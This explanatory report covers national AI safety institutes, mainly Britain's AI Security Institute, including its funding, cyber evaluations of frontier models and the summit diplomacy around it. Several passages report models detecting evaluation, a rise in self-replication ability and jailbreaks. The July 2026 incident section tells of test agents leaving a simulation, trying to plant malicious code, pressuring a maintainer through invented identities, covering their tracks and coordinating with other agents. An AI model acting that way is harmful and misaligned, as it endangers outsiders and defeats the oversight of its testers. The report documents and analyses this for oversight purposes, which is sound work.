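# National AI safety institutes: what they do and whether they need binding law behind them

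## What a national AI safety institute is and how it differs from a regulator

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. Most institutes cannot order a company to do anything. They rely on developers agreeing to show them new models, and if they find something alarming, the developer usually decides what to do. A regulator, by contrast, is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules and to penalise those who break them.

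Names are a poor guide to which bodies are safety institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The European Union's AI Office never had "safety" in its name, and it is a regulator as well as a testing body. Researchers often group all three as safety institutes because their staff do much of the same work.

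### Models, tests and access

These bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, one model might write software, translate a contract and answer questions about viruses. Which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones are released, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

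A statute needs a more precise definition of the models it covers than a testing body does, because a company facing fines needs to know beforehand whether the rule applies to it. A testing body's staff can simply pick the models that worry them most. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill from the US House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

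An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave an everyday example in a paper on its approach to evaluations. Staff wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers, with school interests, hobbies and personality traits, and asked a language model to act as the user's friend and recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for family background. For a teenager keen on French and history, the model recommended diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% when told the parents were affluent, compared with diplomat 13% and historian 74% when told they were less affluent.

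Testers also apply controlled comparison to more dangerous subjects. They run automated sets of questions on biology or hacking, and bring in specialists to attack a model's safeguards, known as red-teaming. In "uplift" studies, they compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary internet search. In agent tests, they give the model software tools and a long task to see how far it gets alone.

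No result of this kind proves a system safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, described the science of evaluation as too new to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. More recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported that frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated, with accuracy of up to 80%, and adjust their outputs. Models could still do this if the tests were required by law.

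Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a model's public release, when the developer can still add a safeguard or delay the launch. Problems are harder to fix after release, and the release may be impossible to undo if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its internal parameters.

Developers usually grant this kind of access by voluntary agreement and may withdraw it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's ministers presented to Parliament, describes work that depends on access to frontier systems but provides no way to obtain it other than asking. The leading companies had promised priority access to a predecessor team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

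### Why governments built their own testers

In 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology objected that developers had no common standard of quality or consistency for their safety research, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. It also said that companies could not run tests touching on national security, because these require "very sensitive knowledge" that only governments have.

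The need for classified knowledge seems the strongest reason for putting testers inside government. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are hard and who is trying to take them, and a state will be reluctant to share that information with a contractor. A good private auditor could, in principle, have dealt with the missing standard and the unverifiable results.

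Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A testing institute lets governments gather evidence in the meantime. The British founding paper fits this reading, since it expected the institute's findings to inform regulation but gave the institute no part in deciding what the regulation would be.

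None of these purposes requires a power to fine anyone, though every one of them requires access to the models.

### What the first institutes had in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three are technical government bodies, built around researchers and housed within a ministry or one of its agencies. They work on the safety of advanced AI, while other departments handle the rest of AI policy, and they have no regulatory powers.

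Araujo and colleagues also sorted the work into three functions, with evaluations at the centre of each:

- Research and testing. Staff examine models and try to improve the methods for doing so. The split of labour was uneven from the start: by late 2024 only Britain had published substantial evaluation work, while Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own.
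- Standards. An institute can help develop a standard by working out a repeatable way to run a test. Setting one, so that it becomes an official and often enforceable rule, is a further step that few institutes planned to take. The American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, whereas Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute.
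- Cooperation. Institutes pass information between companies, researchers and governments. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell each other, and the founding British paper proposed the institute as a trusted go-between.

The list does not include regulation. A medicines regulator can refuse to license a drug. If testers at Britain's AI Safety Institute find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the founding paper gives the institute no responsibility "for any release decisions". The institute called its own work "a secondary check". *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, says that such institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". CFG did not consider the EU's AI Office a safety institute because the office has an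 enforcement role.

### Four kinds of legal backing

People who say that an institute "needs a law behind it" may mean different things. They may want a statutory footing, which means that an act of the legislature, rather than a minister's decision alone, establishes the institute and its duties. They may want information powers, which are legal powers to demand documents, answers or access to a model. They may want stopping powers, which are legal powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Or they may want legal duties on developers, such as testing their own models or reporting serious incidents.

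A legislature can enact any one of these without the others. Imagine four countries, each with a small institute and exactly one relevant law.

| Imaginary country | Its only law | A developer refuses to share a model | Testers find a serious danger | A new government wants the institute gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | An act founds the institute and lists its duties (statutory footing) | The testers go without | They can warn, and the developer decides | Ministers need the legislature's consent |
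| Belmark | The technology minister may demand model access and share it with the institute (information power) | The minister orders access | They can warn, and the developer decides | The minister can close it |
| Corda | The trade minister may take a model off the market (stopping power) | The testers go without | The trade minister can block the release | The minister can close it |
| Dessen | Developers must test their own models and report serious incidents, or pay a fine (developer duties) | The testers go without | They can warn; the developer must report only if an incident occurs | The minister can close it, and the duties on developers remain |

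In practice, the line between an institute and a regulator is less clear than in the table. Corda's trade minister could hint that untested models will face difficulties, and the testers would soon have all the access they wanted. Something like this happened in the United States. The Next Web, a technology news site, described the American testing agreements as voluntary, with no statutory basis and no power to block a release. Yet in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two of the developer Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public use. The Center for American Progress argued that this made the voluntary scheme voluntary "in name only", and that Congress had never explicitly authorised such control. So a government can have the power to stop a model even if its testing institute does not.

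Other government bodies can also have powers to obtain information. Lawfare, a legal publication, pointed to Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets American officials obtain testimony from companies and inspect their books and records. Title VII is meant mainly for administration, so using it to govern frontier models would stretch its purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how several American states have imposed modest legal duties on developers.

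Britain has a well-known institute but no frontier AI law, though it has taken a partial step towards one. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for Members of Parliament, noted that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used the power by October. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report, treated statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and the power to halt deployment as separate gaps, each with its own remedy.

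### The question of credibility

Does a safety institute need binding regulation to be credible? And if it does, which of the four kinds of backing does the work?

Araujo and two colleagues thought that staying out of regulation had helped the first institutes stay small and quick, avoid political fights, and work closely with companies. But officials who rely on a company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it, a danger known as regulatory capture, and a working voluntary arrangement may reduce support for rules. The three researchers also saw merit in combining technical expertise and regulatory capacity in one agency, because the people writing the rules would then understand the models.

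They suggested that companies grant access voluntarily partly because they expect tougher enforcement if they refuse. If so, voluntary access may already depend on law, or at least on the prospect of it, and could weaken once companies stop believing that legislation will come.

"Credible" is a vague word, and a developer may find an institute credible when the public does not. Four tests make an institute's credibility easier to check.

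Timely access means that testers get a model early enough for their work to matter. An observer can compare the date testers received each model with its release date, and count the releases they missed. A few days can make a difference, since the AI Security Institute said its lightest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and its deepest assessments could take several weeks. Missing access is hard to see from outside, so in 2024 MPs wanted the government to name developers that had refused it and publish their reasons, UKAuthority reported. Access can also stop suddenly. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described a 17-day interruption for the British institute that autumn.

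Readers can judge whether an institute is free to publish its findings by comparing the models it has tested with the results it has released, and by checking whether any of those results embarrassed a developer. It would be unreasonable to expect full disclosure. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and it said from the start that it would publish only "a select portion" of results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. Even so, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the institute's accountability as "adequate", based on its published reports and open-source testing software.

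A third requirement is that a bad finding has consequences. This can be checked by tracing what changed between the testers' warning and the model's release, whether a repaired safeguard, a delay, a narrower launch, or nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the early institutes could not compel a pause or impose sanctions. Any consequence therefore had to come from the developer or from another arm of government. Repairs may be made without public disclosure, so this test is hard to apply where little is published. It is most revealing when public and company assessments differ, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in those cases.

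To judge whether an institute has survived a political change, one can compare its budget, senior staff and written mandate before and after a new government takes office. The budget alone can be misleading. In 2024 CFG contrasted Britain's funding commitment to 2030 with the American institute's yearly allocation, which depended heavily on Congress. Both institutes still exist, but their roles have changed. Liu (2026) described how the Trump administration restructured the American body as federal attention moved from AI safety to AI security, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counted two shifts in the British mandate in 15 months.

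## Britain's AI Security Institute: organisation and testing

Britain's institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. The Taskforce built a team of AI researchers inside government with an initial £100 million. That November ministers made the team permanent and named it the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the Taskforce, stayed on as chair.

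The Taskforce also had to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. These jobs had little to do with safety, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept responsibility for them. The testers therefore did not have to promote the technology they were examining, although ministers hoped that safer AI would encourage more people to adopt it.

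DSIT listed four subjects for the first tests. Staff would check whether a model could help people commit cybercrime or build weapons, whether its safeguards withstood attack, and whether it might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. They would also study harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy.

### The change of name

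In February 2025, under the Labour government that had replaced the Conservatives, the institute became the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described what the team already did. He wrote that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias", and that other DSIT programmes dealt with those questions. The institute would concentrate on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

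Kyle described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. Bias and discrimination were among the institute's early subjects, and its worked example of an evaluation in 2024 was about career advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families. Neither subject was among the example research areas listed on the AI Security Institute's website in June 2026. The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's work, or at least confirmed that it had narrowed.

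Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would do joint research with the Home Office, and new partnerships with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. He wanted the institute to test models from every country, not only American ones.

The institute continued its research on loss of control. Kyle himself repeated a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that danger might come from the models as well as from people misusing them. The June 2026 list includes work on overseeing AI systems that do not fully share their operators' aims. The institute also kept studying how AI could sway people's opinions, and has published a study on this in *Science*.

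Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, saw the link to the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and intelligence uses of frontier models. She argued that such uses could endanger national security, because the models have security flaws and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that an institute working "under the banner of security" would examine these systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

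The institute has not declared any system safe in its main publications since then. It ruled out doing so in its founding paper, and its testers later reported finding vulnerabilities in every system they had tried. Khlaaf's point about industry partnerships is harder to answer. Kyle described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with developers, and he had little choice, since the institute could not require anyone to provide a model. To insulate the testers from the companies, Parliament would have to give them another way to obtain models.

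### Its place in government, people and money

The institute was a directorate of DSIT for its first two and a half years. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. According to the UK government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office would also take over AI strategy, and a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, would lead policy from the centre of government. Four months later the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department.

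The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up, arguing that DSIT had only just recovered from an earlier reorganisation and that moving responsibilities again would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. The testers may have benefited from being closer to the prime minister. Still, the episode shows how easily a government can move the institute, since ministers founded it with a policy paper and a later prime minister moved it with an announcement.

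The leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran the institute at the end of 2025 and wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that he had joined only a few months earlier. He was interim director in June 2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors by 29 November, when they wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

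Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She left both posts at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Funding has been steadier. In 2023 ministers promised to keep it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In June 2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year. A month later DSIT's (2026) annual report included £240 million for the institute in a research budget covering the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year, which is slightly less than the June figure.

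In October 2026 the chancellor announced a further £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, but if the institute spent it over the same four years, the average would rise to £90 million a year. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities, which it valued at more than £1.5 billion in June 2026.

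DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 put the institute's technical staff at more than 100, as did the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). That figure excludes policy, strategy and operations staff.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November 2026 that the institute pays less than private companies but has still attracted strong technical people. They cited a January 2026 item on urgent and specialist recruitment from the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government departments' hiring. The founding paper also included a plan for AI companies to lend staff to the institute, and several of its senior people have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A body that pays less than the firms it examines will probably lose people to them, and staff who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. But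 it is hard to see where else a government would find people who have built the kind of models the institute tests.

In his speech, Narayan also gave the institute a larger role in shaping technical standards. He opened with the factory inspectorate, which Britain set up in 1833 because its existing child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the example to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the factory inspectors had laws to enforce from the start, and Britain has not passed a frontier AI law for the AI testers it has hired to enforce.

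### How a test runs: Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but held it back from general release, saying it was too powerful, so "pre-deployment testing" describes this work only loosely. The institute otherwise followed much the same steps as for other models.

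Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. DSIT's annual report lists access agreements with the major frontier developers among the institute's achievements for the year. According to *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute had early access to Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not give the terms of the agreement with Anthropic or the date the testers received the model, so outsiders cannot work out how long they had it.

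The form of access matters as much as the timing. Developers usually fit a model with filters that block dangerous requests. The institute can switch some of these off to see what the model can do without them, as it did in its cyber tests of July 2026. In the Mythos Preview test, staff told the model to attack and gave it access to a network.

The testers then set two kinds of task. One was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's challenges have four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Testers averaged each recent model's results over five runs, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. On expert tasks, which no model could complete before April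 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

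These scores may understate what the model could do in a real attack, because it was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and an attacker with more money might get further. They may also overstate it, because the simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

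In May, the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress than the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, because no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

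Testers pass their findings to the developer and to the rest of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions day-to-day contact with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan wrote that the institute had found many vulnerabilities in AI models, and that working closely with developers made it possible to share information and reduce risks. The institute's account of the Mythos Preview test leaves out what the testers told Anthropic or ministers, so it is impossible to trace whether their findings affected how Anthropic handled the model.

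Advice to ministers sometimes becomes public. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of the letter from the institute's directors to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The directors had written that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles for AI, one of which was independent verification of how developers manage risk. The institute, which has no legal power, was among those he credited with prompting him to speak.

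The last step is publication. For Mythos Preview, the institute released its scores and explained the design and limits of the test. It also advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep logs. Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute was well placed to judge the model because it had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare the results with earlier ones. But the results broadly supported Anthropic's own claim that the model was unusually capable, and confirming such a claim does not require much independence.

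### What the tests have produced

On 18 December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by the trade association techUK, describes the results as aggregated to show general trends. They are therefore more useful for tracking the technology's direction than for judging one company's model. The institute has also published results for individual models, including a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

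The length of certain cyber tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, if AI systems can handle a one-hour task today, they will handle an eight-hour task in two years. AI systems were also outscoring PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work that had previously been beyond their ability.

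The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests measure skills a model would need to evade human control, not whether any model has tried to do so.

Safeguards improved over the same period, but unevenly. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. The comparison covered only certain kinds of malicious request. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

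Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, wrote that the institute had identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" through pre-deployment testing. The testers are therefore finding problems while developers still have time to act. But to judge whether bad findings have consequences, one would also need to know how serious the vulnerabilities were and how many of them the developers fixed before release.

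In 2026 the AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A warning about a closed model's hacking skills may therefore give defenders only about half a year before similar skills are available to everyone. For the same reason, a government that blocked a closed model at home might delay the spread of its skills by only a few months, unless it could also influence open-weight developers abroad.

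The institute has also built Inspect, software for running evaluations. It handles the routine parts of a test, such as giving a model its tasks, recording what the model does and scoring the results. The institute publishes the code, so anyone can use it or check how it works. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. The pair want it to become the standard tool for companies and testers, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm.

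Inspect depends less on developers' goodwill than anything else the institute has produced. Other testers could keep using it during the 17 days in autumn 2026 when the institute's access to new models was interrupted.

### The July 2026 testing incident

In July 2026 the institute compared an existing simulated network with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent went beyond the simulation and took action against real people and organisations on the internet.

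The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long episode involving a single Mythos 5 agent, so the figures overstate how widespread the behaviour was.

In that episode, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found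 and used the accounts it had left behind.

A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented worse outcomes.

No agent broke out of the sealed environment that protects the institute's other systems. Staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. They had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without exceeding the brief. That mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

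The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

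The institute could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. The evidence was mixed, and the institute had not finished its analysis when it published the report.

The institute largely held itself to account. Its own security team raised the alarm, and its own staff investigated and wrote a technical report. The institute notified GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but the two were still discussing the scope when the institute published its account. That account mentions no inquiry by a regulator, a minister or Parliament.

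Publishing the incident counts in the institute's favour. The incident was embarrassing and drew coverage such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and the institute named two developers whose goodwill it depends on. Its decision to publish is better evidence of its freedom to do so than the Mythos Preview results were.

A body that can choose its own reviewer and help set the scope of the review is under little outside control. Giving the institute legal powers over developers would not change that. If Parliament let it demand models with their filters switched off, the same law would also need to set rules for how the institute handles those models.

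The institute's staff now have to justify internet access for a test, whereas they previously granted it by default in cyber work. The institute is extending the tighter network controls already used in all its other evaluations to its simulated networks. It is also adding monitoring to those networks that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It is adding checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff may have missed.

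## Research funding and summits: how countries try to become centres for AI safety

A testing institute is usually only part of a country's attempt to become a centre for AI safety. Governments also fund outside research, build computers for it, recruit scientists, encourage private firms to sell testing services, and host international meetings. Britain has tried all of these. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, although his government was in no hurry to legislate.

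Grants let a government influence work at universities it does not run, including foreign ones. Computing power matters because most universities cannot afford experiments on large models. Private testers can check the thousands of ordinary AI products that a government team of a hundred specialists will never look at. A summit is cheap by comparison, and its host chooses the guests and usually writes the first draft of whatever they sign.

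### Britain's research money

The AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research into ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The scheme began in the summer of 2025 as a £15 million fund, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued at the time that alignment research was moving too slowly to keep up with AI development, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported.

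By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The scheme also offered computing power, advice from the institute's own alignment staff and investment from private funders. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the cloud computing credits at up to £5 million.

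Some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the scheme, as do the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and several charities. The conflict of interest is milder than if the companies paid for testing, because the grants go to outside researchers and the scheme has an advisory board of mostly academics. But if the institute quarrelled with OpenAI over a bad test result, it could now lose research money as well as access to models.

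The February announcement promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that had based its hiring plans on the announcement would have had to reconsider them.

The institute has also run two smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £5 million in total, up to £200,000 per project, for work on safeguards, control, alignment or society's resilience to AI. Its systemic safety grants support research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other essential services come to rely on AI. Ministers announced £8.5 million for this work at the Seoul summit in 2024. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, counted 20 awards of up to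 £200,000, worth about £4 million in total.

The three schemes total roughly £36 million, including the companies' contributions, compared with the institute's budget of £66 million for a single year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset. Every grant that comes with expert advice takes some of those people away from testing.

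Governments spend much more on public computing, but safety research gets only part of the benefit. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the British government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips are enough to study and modify open-weight models, though the leading companies use far more to train new ones. Researchers also use the machine for medicine, climate science and other fields, so counting its whole cost as safety spending would be misleading.

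Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of organisations that has grown up around the institute, including the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI and the companies Apollo Research and Faculty. All three are older than the institute, however. Britain also already had Google DeepMind and several strong universities, and a country without similar companies and universities would probably get less for the same money.

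### A private testing industry

The British government calls checking AI systems "assurance", which ranges from advice on risk management to technical tests of a model. Ministers often quote figures for the sector's size, some of which are current estimates and others forecasts. The first three figures below come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), and the rest come from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

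| Figure | Source | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| £1.01 billion a year added to the economy | DSIT | Estimate of the existing market |
| 12,572 jobs at 524 firms | DSIT | Estimate of the existing market |
| £6.53 billion by 2035 | DSIT | Forecast, if growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years |
| £18.8 billion by 2035 | UK government | Forecast, if Britain removes barriers to the wider use of AI |
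| £11 million innovation fund | UK government | Promised spending, with a first round due in spring 2026 |

The forecast for 2035 almost tripled in ten months. The lower figure implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024, and the higher one about 30%. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the larger forecast is for 2030, which would require much faster growth, but the roadmap's date is 2035.

The estimate of jobs should also be treated with some caution, because 225 of the 524 firms are AI developers and only 84 specialise in assurance. The specialists account for £360 million of the £1.01 billion. People who check products at the company that built them may do useful work, but they cannot replace independent testers.

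The roadmap is modest. It sets up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills testers need and list the information they should get from clients. Officials also considered certifying testing methods and accrediting firms, but decided the market was too immature for either.

Private testers have the same trouble getting access as the government's institute does. A client may refuse to share information because it is commercially sensitive, or because nobody at the company sees the risk. For now, the government plans to develop guidelines and consider later how to get companies to follow them.

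A shortage of customers may be the bigger problem. DSIT's economic analysis found uncertainty about Britain's future rules, and some British buyers were looking to the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when choosing assurance services. Some of the demand for Britain's testing industry therefore comes from foreign laws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest government purchasing as another source. Ministers could require domestic, certified testers for AI in critical infrastructure, and private clients might then trust the same firms.

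### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak wanted governments, including China's, to agree that frontier AI carried serious risks. All 28 governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding promise to cooperate on those risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Both China and the United States were among the signatories. Some companies also agreed to let Britain's new institute test their models before release, but China was not part of the smaller group of governments that backed the testing plan on the second day.

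South Korea hosted the next meeting in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. The Seoul Declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and governments agreed to form the international network of safety institutes. China did not sign this time, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China remained open to future meetings. The summit's most important result was a set of promises from AI companies.

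France widened the agenda again when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment in French AI, and on the eve of the summit he announced €109 billion, mostly private money. The summit's statement covered inclusion, jobs, energy use and open AI development, and about 60 countries and international bodies signed it, including China.

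The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice-President JD Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation. The British government, which had started the summit series, complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days later, Kyle renamed the institute.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India wanted to give poorer countries a larger say in AI and wider access to it, and frontier risks took up less of the agenda than at Bletchley. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Several developers also voluntarily promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced the expanded Alignment Project on the closing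 day. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

Some governments that had earlier withheld their signatures signed in New Delhi, partly because the text required little of them. Governments that disagree about regulation can all endorse access, skills and trustworthy AI.

### The institutes that hosts built

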